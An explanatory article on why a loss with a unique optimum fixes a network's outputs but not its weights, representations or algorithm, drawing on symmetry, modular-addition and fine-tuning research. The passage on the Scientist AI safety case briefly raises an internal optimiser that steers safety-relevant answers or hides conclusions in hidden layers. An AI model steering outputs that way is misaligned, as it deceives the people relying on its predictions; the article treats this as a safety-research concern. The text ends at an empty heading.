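# Unique optimal outputs and non-unique internal mechanisms in neural networks

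## What does a loss with a unique best output determine?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a body of data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, has exactly one best set of outputs, so any two networks that reach the lowest possible loss return the same probabilities on the data. However, many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and they can do so through different intermediate steps.

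Knowing which properties of a network follow from a low loss, and which come from somewhere else, helps in predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and in working out how it computes its outputs. The distinction also matters for Scientist AI, an AI safety proposal whose safety case starts from a training objective with a single best solution.

### Cross-entropy and its minimum

A predictor is a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible output. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and returns probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose that inputs x come from a fixed distribution and that, for each x, the output y occurs with true probability p(y|x), while the predictor gives it probability q(y|x). Cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss, is −log q(y|x) when y occurs. It is zero if the predictor gave y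 a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The expected loss is the average over input-output pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

To find the minimum, add and subtract the logarithm of the true probability:

−log q(y|x) = −log p(y|x) + log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

Now average over y for a fixed x. The average of −log p(y|x) is the entropy of the true distribution at x, H(x), which measures how unpredictable the output remains even to someone who knows p. The average of log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) is the KL divergence from truth to prediction, KL(x), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging over x as well gives

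expected loss = average of H(x) + average of KL(x)

The entropy does not contain q, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which cannot fall below zero. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. If t = q(y|x) / p(y|x), then the average of log t over the outputs that can occur is at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Since KL(x) is minus that average, it is at least zero, and it is zero only when q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every y. The minimum expected loss is therefore the average entropy, and only the true conditional distribution achieves it. A loss-optimal network is one that achieves this minimum.

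The proof in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) has the same structure. The KL divergence is non-negative at each input, so its average is also non-negative. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) states more exactly that the uniqueness holds "up to null sets", which are sets of inputs with total probability zero. For example, if x is a temperature reading with unlimited decimals, any single value has probability zero, so a predictor could return nonsense at that value without changing its expected loss.

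The result holds under two conditions. First, the input must lie in the support, the set of inputs to which the data distribution gives a probability above zero, because the KL divergence at any other input has weight zero in the average. Second, some setting of the network's weights must yield the true probabilities. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) makes this second assumption explicit by requiring the class of models to be "sufficiently rich", and only then concludes that all minimisers induce the same output distribution. If the class cannot express the true probabilities, its lowest achievable loss is above the average entropy, and the argument above does not rule out several different output distributions tying for it.

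The expected loss also differs from the loss on a finite training set. If every training input appears once, with one label, a predictor reaches the lowest training loss by memorising the labels and giving each of them probability 1. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call training that reaches a minimum of the training loss the "interpolation regime", and training that also reaches a minimum of the test loss the "saturation regime". They argue that large language models belong in the saturation regime. The uniqueness result applies to the ideal form of that regime.

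### An example with two bits

Suppose the input is two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each occur a quarter of the time. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the bits differ and 0.1 if they are equal.

At every input, one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. This is the minimum loss, and it is above zero because the label is partly random. The only predictor that reaches it returns 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for the four inputs in order.

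Suppose a predictor returns 0.8 for the input 01, where the correct probability is 0.9. The KL divergence there is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. Since 01 makes up a quarter of the inputs, the expected loss rises by 0.009, to 0.334. A prediction of 0.99 is off by almost the same amount in the other direction, but its KL divergence is larger, at 0.144 nats. A predictor that ignores the bits and always returns 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693.

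A loss of 0.693 is also the best that a logistic regression can achieve on this task. The model converts a weighted sum of a and b into a probability, and no weighted sum can be high for 01 and 10 while staying low for 00 and 11. Its optimum is 0.5 for every input, so here the model fails because it can't express the correct predictions. The support condition would fail if 11 never came up. The loss would then determine only the other three predictions, and a model that computed "a or b" would do exactly as well as one that computed "a differs from b".

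With all four inputs present, a model has to separate unequal pairs from equal ones, but arithmetic offers several ways of doing that:

- the absolute value of a − b;
- a + b − 2ab;
- the remainder of a + b on division by 2.

Each formula gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs. If each model outputs 0.1 + 0.8d, where d is its formula's result, all three models return identical probabilities and have the same loss, 0.325 nats. One formula subtracts and drops the sign, one uses a product, and one counts ones and checks whether the count is odd. The loss has no term that could favor one formula over another, although the formulas do give different results once a and b can take values other than 0 and 1.

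Real training stops short of the minimum, but a nearly minimal loss still limits the error on common inputs. For an output with two values, the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)², by Pinsker's inequality. So if the expected loss exceeds the minimum by δ, and a given input occurs with probability w, the prediction at that input can be wrong by at most √(δ/(2w)). In the example above, δ is 0.009 and w is a quarter, which caps the error at 0.14; the actual error was 0.1. For an input that occurs once in a million draws, the same excess loss allows any prediction.

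### When the target is a posterior

So far p has described how the world produces labels. The same mathematics applies when the target is what one should believe given limited evidence. A Bayesian posterior consists of the probabilities that follow from a stated prior and a fixed dataset by the rules of probability. Calculating it exactly usually requires far too much computation, but a network can learn to approximate it.

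Prior-data fitted networks are a working example. As *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes them, the designer specifies a prior over possible tasks and draws many artificial datasets from it. The network receives a dataset and a test input and returns a distribution over outcomes, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on held-out examples. In the decomposition, x is the dataset plus the test input, and p(y|x) is the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of the outcome after averaging over all tasks still possible given the dataset. That distribution is the unique best output, although nobody calculates it during training.

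In a variant of the two-bit task, the rule is either "label 1 is likely if the bits differ" or "label 1 is likely if they are equal", with even odds, and the label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 as before. The network sees one labelled example, the pair 01 with label 1. By Bayes' rule, the first rule now has probability 0.9. The best prediction that the pair 10 has label 1 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which neither rule alone would give. Its expected loss is 0.471 nats, 0.146 more than if the rule were known. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) splits a trained network's excess loss into its distance from the posterior predictive and the uncertainty that finite data leave. More training can remove the first part, but only more examples in the dataset can remove the second, which is 0.146 nats here.

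### Scientist AI

Scientist AI aims at a posterior over much more than labels for bit pairs. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, designed it and announced its formal safety case in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Its central component is called the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor's only aim as modelling the world accurately and neutrally, as good scientific theories do, in contrast to assistants whose training rewards them for pleasing people.

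*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal account. It starts with statements in natural language, mathematics or code that are either true or false, such as a statement that it rains in Montreal on a given date. A query is a pair (x, y), which is a request for the probability of y given x. The paper fixes a countable family of such queries, of bounded length, and defines a Predictor as a function that assigns each query in the family one number between 0 and 1. The function is stateless, meaning that the number depends only on the current query.

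A step called epistemic contextualization marks each record in the training data as either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement) or a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a given time and place. A Flat Earth Society page thus enters the data as the fact that the society made a claim, while the truth of that claim is a separate hypothesis with its own probability. The dataset of these records, D, stays fixed throughout the training run. If the Predictor's deployed outputs later affect the world, records of those effects may join an enlarged dataset for a future run, but they do not feed back into the current one.

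A prior over causal models of the world, together with D, then defines the posterior P. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J with these properties:

J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Predictor Q other than P

Cross-entropy fits this pattern once the entropy is subtracted. The average KL divergence that remains is zero at the target, but it is positive everywhere else only if every query has positive weight. The paper also requires J to be a weighted average of per-query losses, with a minimum total weight for the queries that matter to safety but no minimum for individual queries. A query with zero weight would break uniqueness. A query with a tiny weight w has a unique answer at the exact minimum, but the bound of √(δ/2w) above leaves that answer nearly unconstrained when the loss is slightly above the minimum.

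The 2026 paper states what J must do but not how to construct it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the design, suggests candidates, including generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. These use the fact that a theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. This product can often be computed for a single theory even when the sum over all theories cannot. A GFlowNet loss compares the network's probabilities with these products, and it is exactly zero only when the two are proportional throughout. Since the training examples can be synthetic, accuracy is limited by computing power rather than the supply of data. At scale, however, the probability of the data under a theory is itself intractable, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so a network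 has to approximate that as well.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 for requiring a single solution, because if several answers to a query were equally correct, a hidden process inside the system could choose among them to influence events. They single out queries whose condition contradicts what is already known. Such a condition has probability zero, and since a conditional probability is a ratio with the condition's probability in the denominator, the ratio is undefined and any number satisfies the objective. They propose keeping such queries away from the system. The 2026 paper likewise uses a Bayesian form of the support condition, defining the posterior only where the condition and the dataset together have positive probability. Its uniqueness requirement therefore makes sense only for a query family with no contradictory conditions.

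Self-fulfilling forecasts also threaten uniqueness. A published forecast that a bank will fail may make it fail, while a reassuring one may prevent the failure, and both would turn out right. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating the published forecast as an intervention. The Predictor estimates how likely failure is if the published forecast is 0.7, or if it is 0.1, and each of those questions has one posterior answer, so the target stays unique. Someone must still choose which forecast to publish, and the system leaves that choice to separate code outside the Predictor, under explicit and audited rules.

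The posterior for a proven theorem is exactly 1, but trainable Predictors return numbers strictly between 0 and 1. In such cases, training approaches the minimum loss but never attains it, so the requirement is that any sequence of Predictors whose loss tends to the minimum also tends to the posterior for each query. The posterior itself can be wrong about the world if the prior is poor or the data are thin, as the paper acknowledges. It uses "honest" to mean faithful to the posterior.

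### Four levels of identifiability

J compares tables of answers. A Predictor is defined as a list of queries with a number beside each, so two networks that produce the same list are the same Predictor, even if their weights are very different. The uniqueness requirement therefore cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues concede that hidden layers might hold conclusions that never appear in the outputs. They also remain concerned that an optimiser within the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers on which safety depends.

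They reply that any steering must happen through the answers. At the exact minimum of the loss, this is convincing for every query in the family, because the numbers equal the posterior whatever process computes them, so a process with its own aims cannot change them to pursue those aims. Short of the minimum, it could, and for that case they give a separate bound on how often training yields a dangerous Predictor. The argument also does not cover inputs outside the family.

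A property is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely, possibly up to a stated set of harmless changes. Here the evidence is that a network has reached the minimum expected loss, and one can ask about identifiability at four levels. In the table, "mechanism" means how a network gets from input to output. It covers the network's representations, which are the patterns of internal activation that inputs produce, and its algorithm, which is a step-by-step description of the computation.

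| Level | Two networks agree at this level if | Does minimum loss force agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the support | they return the same probabilities on every input that occurs | Yes, if the networks can express the true distribution |
| Outputs everywhere | they return the same probabilities on every possible input | Only if every possible input occurs |
| Mechanism | they get from input to output in the same way | Not in general |
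| Weights | they have the same numbers in the same places | No |

Two networks that match on one row of the table also match on every row above it, but not necessarily on the rows below. Identical weights imply an identical mechanism, and an identical mechanism, described in full, implies identical outputs on every input. But networks with the same mechanism can have different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing the mechanism or the outputs, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists this among the simple symmetries that make the structure of almost all artificial networks non-identifiable. Networks with the same outputs on every input can also have different mechanisms. For example, the absolute value of a − b equals the larger number minus the smaller for any a and b, but dropping the sign of the difference is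 a different procedure from sorting the numbers before subtracting.

The decomposition of cross-entropy proves uniqueness only for outputs on the support. This resolves an apparent contradiction between Reizinger and colleagues, who describe the minimum of a language model's test loss as non-unique, and the Scientist AI papers, which build on a unique minimum. Reizinger and colleagues count two models as different if they complete some zero-probability prompt differently, which they call functional non-identifiability. They treat different weights that produce the same function as a separate matter, parameter non-identifiability. Bengio and colleagues count only the answers to a fixed family of queries. If J gives every query in that family some weight, the support is the whole family, and the top two rows of the table coincide for it. The rows for mechanism and weights do not change.

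## How different can networks be inside when their outputs are identical?

Two networks with identical outputs but different weights may differ only in how their parts are numbered, or they may differ in their intermediate steps.

### Harmless changes to the weights

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves a network's output unchanged on every input. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The output is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Each part of this structure creates its own symmetries, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

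The most familiar symmetry is permutation. Swapping hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Other symmetries depend on the activation function. The S-shaped tanh function satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its activation. Reversing the signs of its outgoing weights then cancels the effect. A layer of ten different tanh units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders and 2^10 = 1,024 sign combinations, so about 3.7 billion weight settings produce exactly the same output.

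A ReLU unit has infinitely many equivalent settings. It returns its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then leaves the network's output unchanged.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a larger family of symmetries. A transformer's attention heads control how much each position in a text draws on the others. To score a pair of positions, a head multiplies the vector x at one position by a query matrix and the vector x′ at the other by a key matrix, and takes the dot product of the results:

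score = (x W_Q)(x′ W_K)ᵀ = x (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x′ᵀ

An attention head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect its scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q G⁻¹ and W_K with W_K Gᵀ leaves that product unchanged, because G⁻¹ and G cancel. The value and output matrices, which carry content from one position to another, can be changed in the same way. If a head uses 64 numbers for each query and key, G has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to choose for every head in every layer.

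We can conclude little about mechanisms from these large numbers. Permuting hidden units is like renaming the variables in a program, which changes the text but not what the program does. The 3.7 billion settings of the tanh layer are likewise all ways of writing down one mechanism. Rescaling and the matrix G do change the values inside the network, but the next weights undo the change exactly.

For tanh networks, the list has been proved complete under some conditions. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs by Sussmann (1992) and by Fefferman and Markel (1993) that two tanh networks with the same output on every input have the same layout and the same weights, up to permutations and sign flips, and therefore the same mechanism. The conditions exclude redundant parts, such as a unit with outgoing weights of zero, whose incoming weights could be anything. The theorems do not cover networks whose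 outputs are only nearly identical on the support, which is all that a low loss guarantees.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) list several ways ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, meaning symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. If a unit in a later layer is inactive on every input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two units in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, because on each input at least one of them outputs zero. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, they estimated that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider together. Training could change these figures.

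In 2026 mathematicians obtained complete descriptions for some small architectures. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, covers networks with one hidden layer. Apart from permutation, rescaling and obvious redundancies such as duplicate units, only one class of symmetries remains, and it comes from the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is this pair of networks, each with three hidden units:

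f(x, y) = relu(x + y − 2) + relu(−x − 1) + relu(−y − 1) − 6

g(x, y) = relu(2 − x − y) + relu(x + 1) + relu(y + 1) − 10

By the identity, f − g = (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4 = 0 for all x and y. At the point (0, 0), for example, both networks return −6, but no hidden unit is active in f and all three are active in g. Each unit of f is active exactly where its counterpart in g is inactive, and no renumbering or rescaling can turn one network into the other.

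This works only because the three terms in x and y cancel, and a small change to f's weights would normally break the cancellation. Ramakrishnan proves that every parameter setting of a one-hidden-layer network has another arbitrarily close to it whose only symmetries are permutation and rescaling. The example also contradicts a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues used to prove that such settings exist in every ReLU network whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their theorem may well be true, but the proof needs another step.

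With more layers, redundancy no longer depends on such a coincidence. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the equivalent weight settings of a typical network in one family with two hidden layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a boundary in input space. If every unit in the second is off along that entire boundary, the boundary does not affect the output, so its position can vary. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also built networks that have more than the standard symmetries, even though each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has only the standard ones. Checking each pair separately would miss the extra symmetries. For the family they classified, however, a program can decide in polynomial time whether two weight settings compute the same function.

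### Different representations for the same output

Even simple functions allow very different internal representations. A network with two weights can compute y = 2x as y = w₂w₁x, where w₁x is the hidden activation. Every pair of weights whose product is 2 is optimal, including (1, 2), (10, 0.2) and (−4, −0.5), so the hidden activation can be any nonzero multiple of x. These activations differ only in scale and sign, but with a second input and a second hidden unit they can differ in more ways.

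Suppose the network also receives a number z that doesn't affect the correct answer, 2x. Network A has the hidden activations (√2·x, 0) and multiplies the first by √2 to get 2x. Network B has the hidden activations (x + 5z, 5z) and returns twice the first minus twice the second, which is 2x + 10z − 10z = 2x. Both networks therefore have the same output for every x and z, but their hidden activations can be very different. For the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1), network A's representations point in opposite directions, while network B's are (6, 5) and (4, 5), which point in almost the same direction. Someone who inspected B's hidden layer would conclude that it mostly represents z.

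In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out how far this freedom extends. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x with no activation function, and derived a formula for every weight setting that minimises the mean squared error on a dataset. Like cross-entropy, this loss fixes the best outputs on the data. The only restriction on the architecture is that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. A setting is optimal exactly when

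W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx

where Σ_xx is the average of xxᵀ over the data and Σ_yx is the average of yxᵀ. The condition restricts the product of the two matrices, while the hidden representation W₁x depends on W₁ alone.

The formula divides the input space into directions that affect the answer, directions that vary in the data but don't affect the answer, and directions that never occur in the data. W₁ must keep the relevant directions distinct, but it can stretch and mix them in any way that W₂ can reverse. It can also add irrelevant directions, as network B does with z, as long as W₂ can cancel them. W₁ can do anything with directions that never occur without changing the loss.

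The resulting representations can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the network learns where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. They found an optimal setting for which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They compare representations using a table of the dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. In the elephant network, this table is unrelated to the hierarchy.

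Extra requirements can remove this freedom. If an optimal network must also have the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares, its hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection. In the network for y = 2x, for example, the smallest weights are both √2 or both −√2. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so the table of dot products is fixed, and in the hierarchy task it partly reflects the hierarchy. Minimising the hidden activations and output weights instead also fixes the table, but generally with different values. Requiring only that the overall map W₂W₁ be small leaves the hidden layer nearly as free as before.

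Braun and colleagues then asked which practical advantages would favour the restricted solutions. Robustness to input noise does not favour them, because the effect of input noise depends only on the overall map. For example, networks A and B both double an error in x, and an error in z does not affect either network's output. Accuracy on a second dataset does not favour them either, because the optimal networks that are most accurate on it still have nearly arbitrary representations.

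Noise in the weights does restrict the representation. If independent errors with variance s² disturb both weights of the network for y = 2x, the expected squared error in the output is

s²(w₁² + w₂²)x² + s⁴x²

With s = 0.1 and x = 1, the typical error is about 0.2 for the weights (√2, √2) and about 1.0 for (10, 0.2). At the input (1, 1), the main error term is 6s² for network A and 77s² for network B. B does worse because it relies on large quantities cancelling, and they no longer cancel exactly when the weights are disturbed. For the general linear case, Braun and colleagues proved that, when the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the only optimal networks that minimise the expected loss under weight noise are those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights. Noise or a penalty on large weights during training can therefore push networks towards similar representations,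 although the original loss does not.

Researchers who compare networks by their representations need to allow for internal differences that don't affect the output. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the set of optimal weights, keeping the output fixed. A simple decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate. When they predicted one network's hidden activations from another's, success depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function.

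Nonlinear networks can also differ inside while producing the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the probabilities behind those predictions could change, and so could the cross-entropy loss. Braun and colleagues could also make the table of dot products unrelated to the task using only changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights.

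The altered networks were built deliberately, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks found by two different search processes. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single image shows its output for every input. The activations of each hidden unit also form an image. One network evolved in Picbreeder, a project in which networks evolved without a fixed target, and it outputs a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to reproduce the same picture by gradient descent, the standard training method.

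The hidden layers of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, units tend to represent whole features of the picture, and changing a weight tends to alter only one feature. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others. The example involves very small networks and one type of task, so their suggestion that large models have the same defect remains a hypothesis. But it shows that networks can still differ in mechanism when the training data cover every input that matters.

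### Clock and Pizza

So far the differences have been in representations. Researchers have disputed whether trained networks also use different algorithms for the same task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Most of the networks in the dispute add modulo 59. They receive two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, give each possible answer c a score, and convert the scores to probabilities.

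Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had described an algorithm now known as Clock:

1. Place each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b.
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. For example, cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).
3. Give each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

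On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and reported a second algorithm, Pizza, which does not multiply:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. It lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, and all pairs with the same answer share that line.
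3. Double the angle of the line, using absolute values. This is possible because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.
4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on the line at 195°, and twice 195° is 390°, or 1 o'clock again. The lines divide the disc into thin slices, which is where the name comes from.

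The extra factor in Pizza's score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so Pizza cannot distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

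Zhong and colleagues drew their evidence from two types of transformer, one with ordinary attention and one in which every position received the same fixed attention, which removes the main means of multiplying. Pizza averages a and b first, so its scores should respond equally to small changes in the coordinates of either number, whereas Clock's generally should not. This symmetry measured 99.37% in the fixed-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one. When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and Clock's for about 75%.

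They also trained networks between the two extremes by blending fixed with ordinary attention, and found that the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Some networks may have combined both algorithms. Clock and Pizza also covered only some of the solutions, because just 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged their input numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%.

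Clock and Pizza assign different scores, but their output probabilities become the same as the loss approaches its minimum. Each sum has only one correct answer, so the best possible output gives that answer a probability of 1. With a modulus of 59, both formulas give the correct answer the highest score for every pair of inputs. Multiplying all the scores by an ever larger constant therefore moves either network's output towards this optimum.

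### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

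Since 59 is prime, exact remainders cannot narrow down the answer in this way, but frequencies can do something similar. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. A score based on this frequency alone gives the right answer 1 and the number 7 above it 0.99, so it hardly separates them. At frequency 3, the same wrong answer gets −0.62. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0.38 for the wrong one. Each frequency gives high scores to a different group of candidates, and the right answer is in every group.

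McCracken and colleagues call such groups "approximate cosets" and describe the common algorithm as a template in which a network chooses a few frequencies, finds the group of likely answers for each, and combines them. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same way of exploring a graph whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. Clock and Pizza would then be two implementations of the same template.

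The template also predicts that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and ordinary multilayer networks. When they replaced hidden units with the simple waves that the theory predicts, many networks kept their full accuracy. But in networks with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the input numbers, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why adding a layer or learned placements reduces this number so sharply.

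In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that Clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined the totals that the units compute before applying ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed a filled disc, as Pizza's midpoints do. The original description of Clock implies that its points would form a circle instead.

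Their argument rests on what the units in the first hidden layer compute. Nearly every unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency. If the two waves also have the same phase, meaning that they peak at the same number, the units' activations together form a disc. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc appeared in Clock, in Pizza and in a simpler network that adds the coordinates of a and b at the start. The torus appeared in a network that receives the two sets of coordinates side by side. The order of the two numbers can be recovered from a point on the torus but not from a point on the disc, which corresponds to the midpoint between their positions on a circle.

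At a finer level of description, even Pizza had a step missing. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the hidden layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, which did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the method in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in a certain direction φ, and its outgoing weights favour answers at the angle 2φ. The units' directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates the integral

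∫ relu(cos(s − φ)) · cos(θ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − θ)

taken over the full circle. Here s is half the sum of the two angles and θ is the angle of the candidate answer, so the result is highest when θ = 2s. In effect, the layer performs numerical integration, with each unit supplying one rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues also found weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These help with the nearly opposite pairs on which Pizza is weak, and they make the scores of some Pizza networks look more like Clock's.

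Whether two of these networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail. If an algorithm is a way of combining groups of likely answers, Clock and Pizza are the same. If it includes the shape of the hidden representation, the published Clock and Pizza networks still match, but the network with the torus differs from both. If it includes how the scores depend on a − b, the two published networks differ, according to measurements by Zhong and colleagues. If an algorithm is defined only by its output, all successful networks use the same one, since they all return the correct sum.

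The suitable level of detail depends on what the description is for. The template of McCracken and colleagues predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Pizza's formula predicts which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong after losing some of its frequencies, but the template does not. The question of whether all networks converge on one algorithm is well defined only once a level is chosen. Even then, there may be no single answer, because several algorithms may fit the activations of one fixed network.

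### Further training

Internal differences can also matter when developers fine-tune a trained model, which means continuing to train it on new data. Reizinger and colleagues point out in their *Position* paper that models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, because training adjusts the weights, and the effect of an adjustment depends on what the weights already are.

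Suppose, for example, that the network for y = 2x is trained on a new task, y = 3x, with one step of gradient descent on half the squared error at x = 1. With a step size of 0.01, the step adds 0.01 × w₂ to w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ to w₂. If the weights start at (√2, √2), their product rises from 2 to 2.04. If they start at (10, 0.2), it rises to 3.0006, so the network has almost learned the new task in one step. With a step size of 0.05, the first network's product rises to 2.2, while the second's overshoots to 7. Large, unequal weights make a network sensitive to adjustment, just as they make it sensitive to noise. Rescaling therefore preserves the output but can change how the network responds to further training. Permutations and sign flips don't change the output or the response to training, since gradient descent treats the altered copy in the same way as the original.

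Networks A and B both return 2x whatever the value of z, so no test of outputs can tell them apart, but fine-tuning can make their outputs differ even on inputs it doesn't train on. Suppose each network takes one training step, with a step size of 0.1, on the single example x = 1, z = 0 with the new answer 3. Network A's output for that example rises from 2 to 2.42, and its output for x = 0, z = 1 stays at 0. Network B's output for the training example rises to 2.92, but its output for x = 0, z = 1 changes from 0 to 0.5. This happens because the step changes only one of B's two outgoing weights, so the two contributions from z no longer cancel.

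Kumar and colleagues worry that something similar happens in large models. If a model had separate procedures for arithmetic in calculus and physics problems, a better arithmetic method learned for calculus would not carry over to physics. They have not measured whether this happens.

Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. Training the larger network favoured a flatter solution, one where small changes to the weights raised the loss less than they did in the embedded solution. The two solutions had the same loss before fine-tuning, but afterwards their accuracy on a later task differed by 10%. Two models with equal loss can still produce different outputs, so some of that gap could come from differences in what they already computed on rare inputs.

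## What must all optimal predictors have in common inside?

Optimal predictors can differ internally only within limits. In many models, the output probabilities almost determine the last layer of activations. Earlier in the network, an optimal predictor must hold the information its forecasts depend on, but it can store that information in many forms. An agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must hold even more information.

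### The last layer

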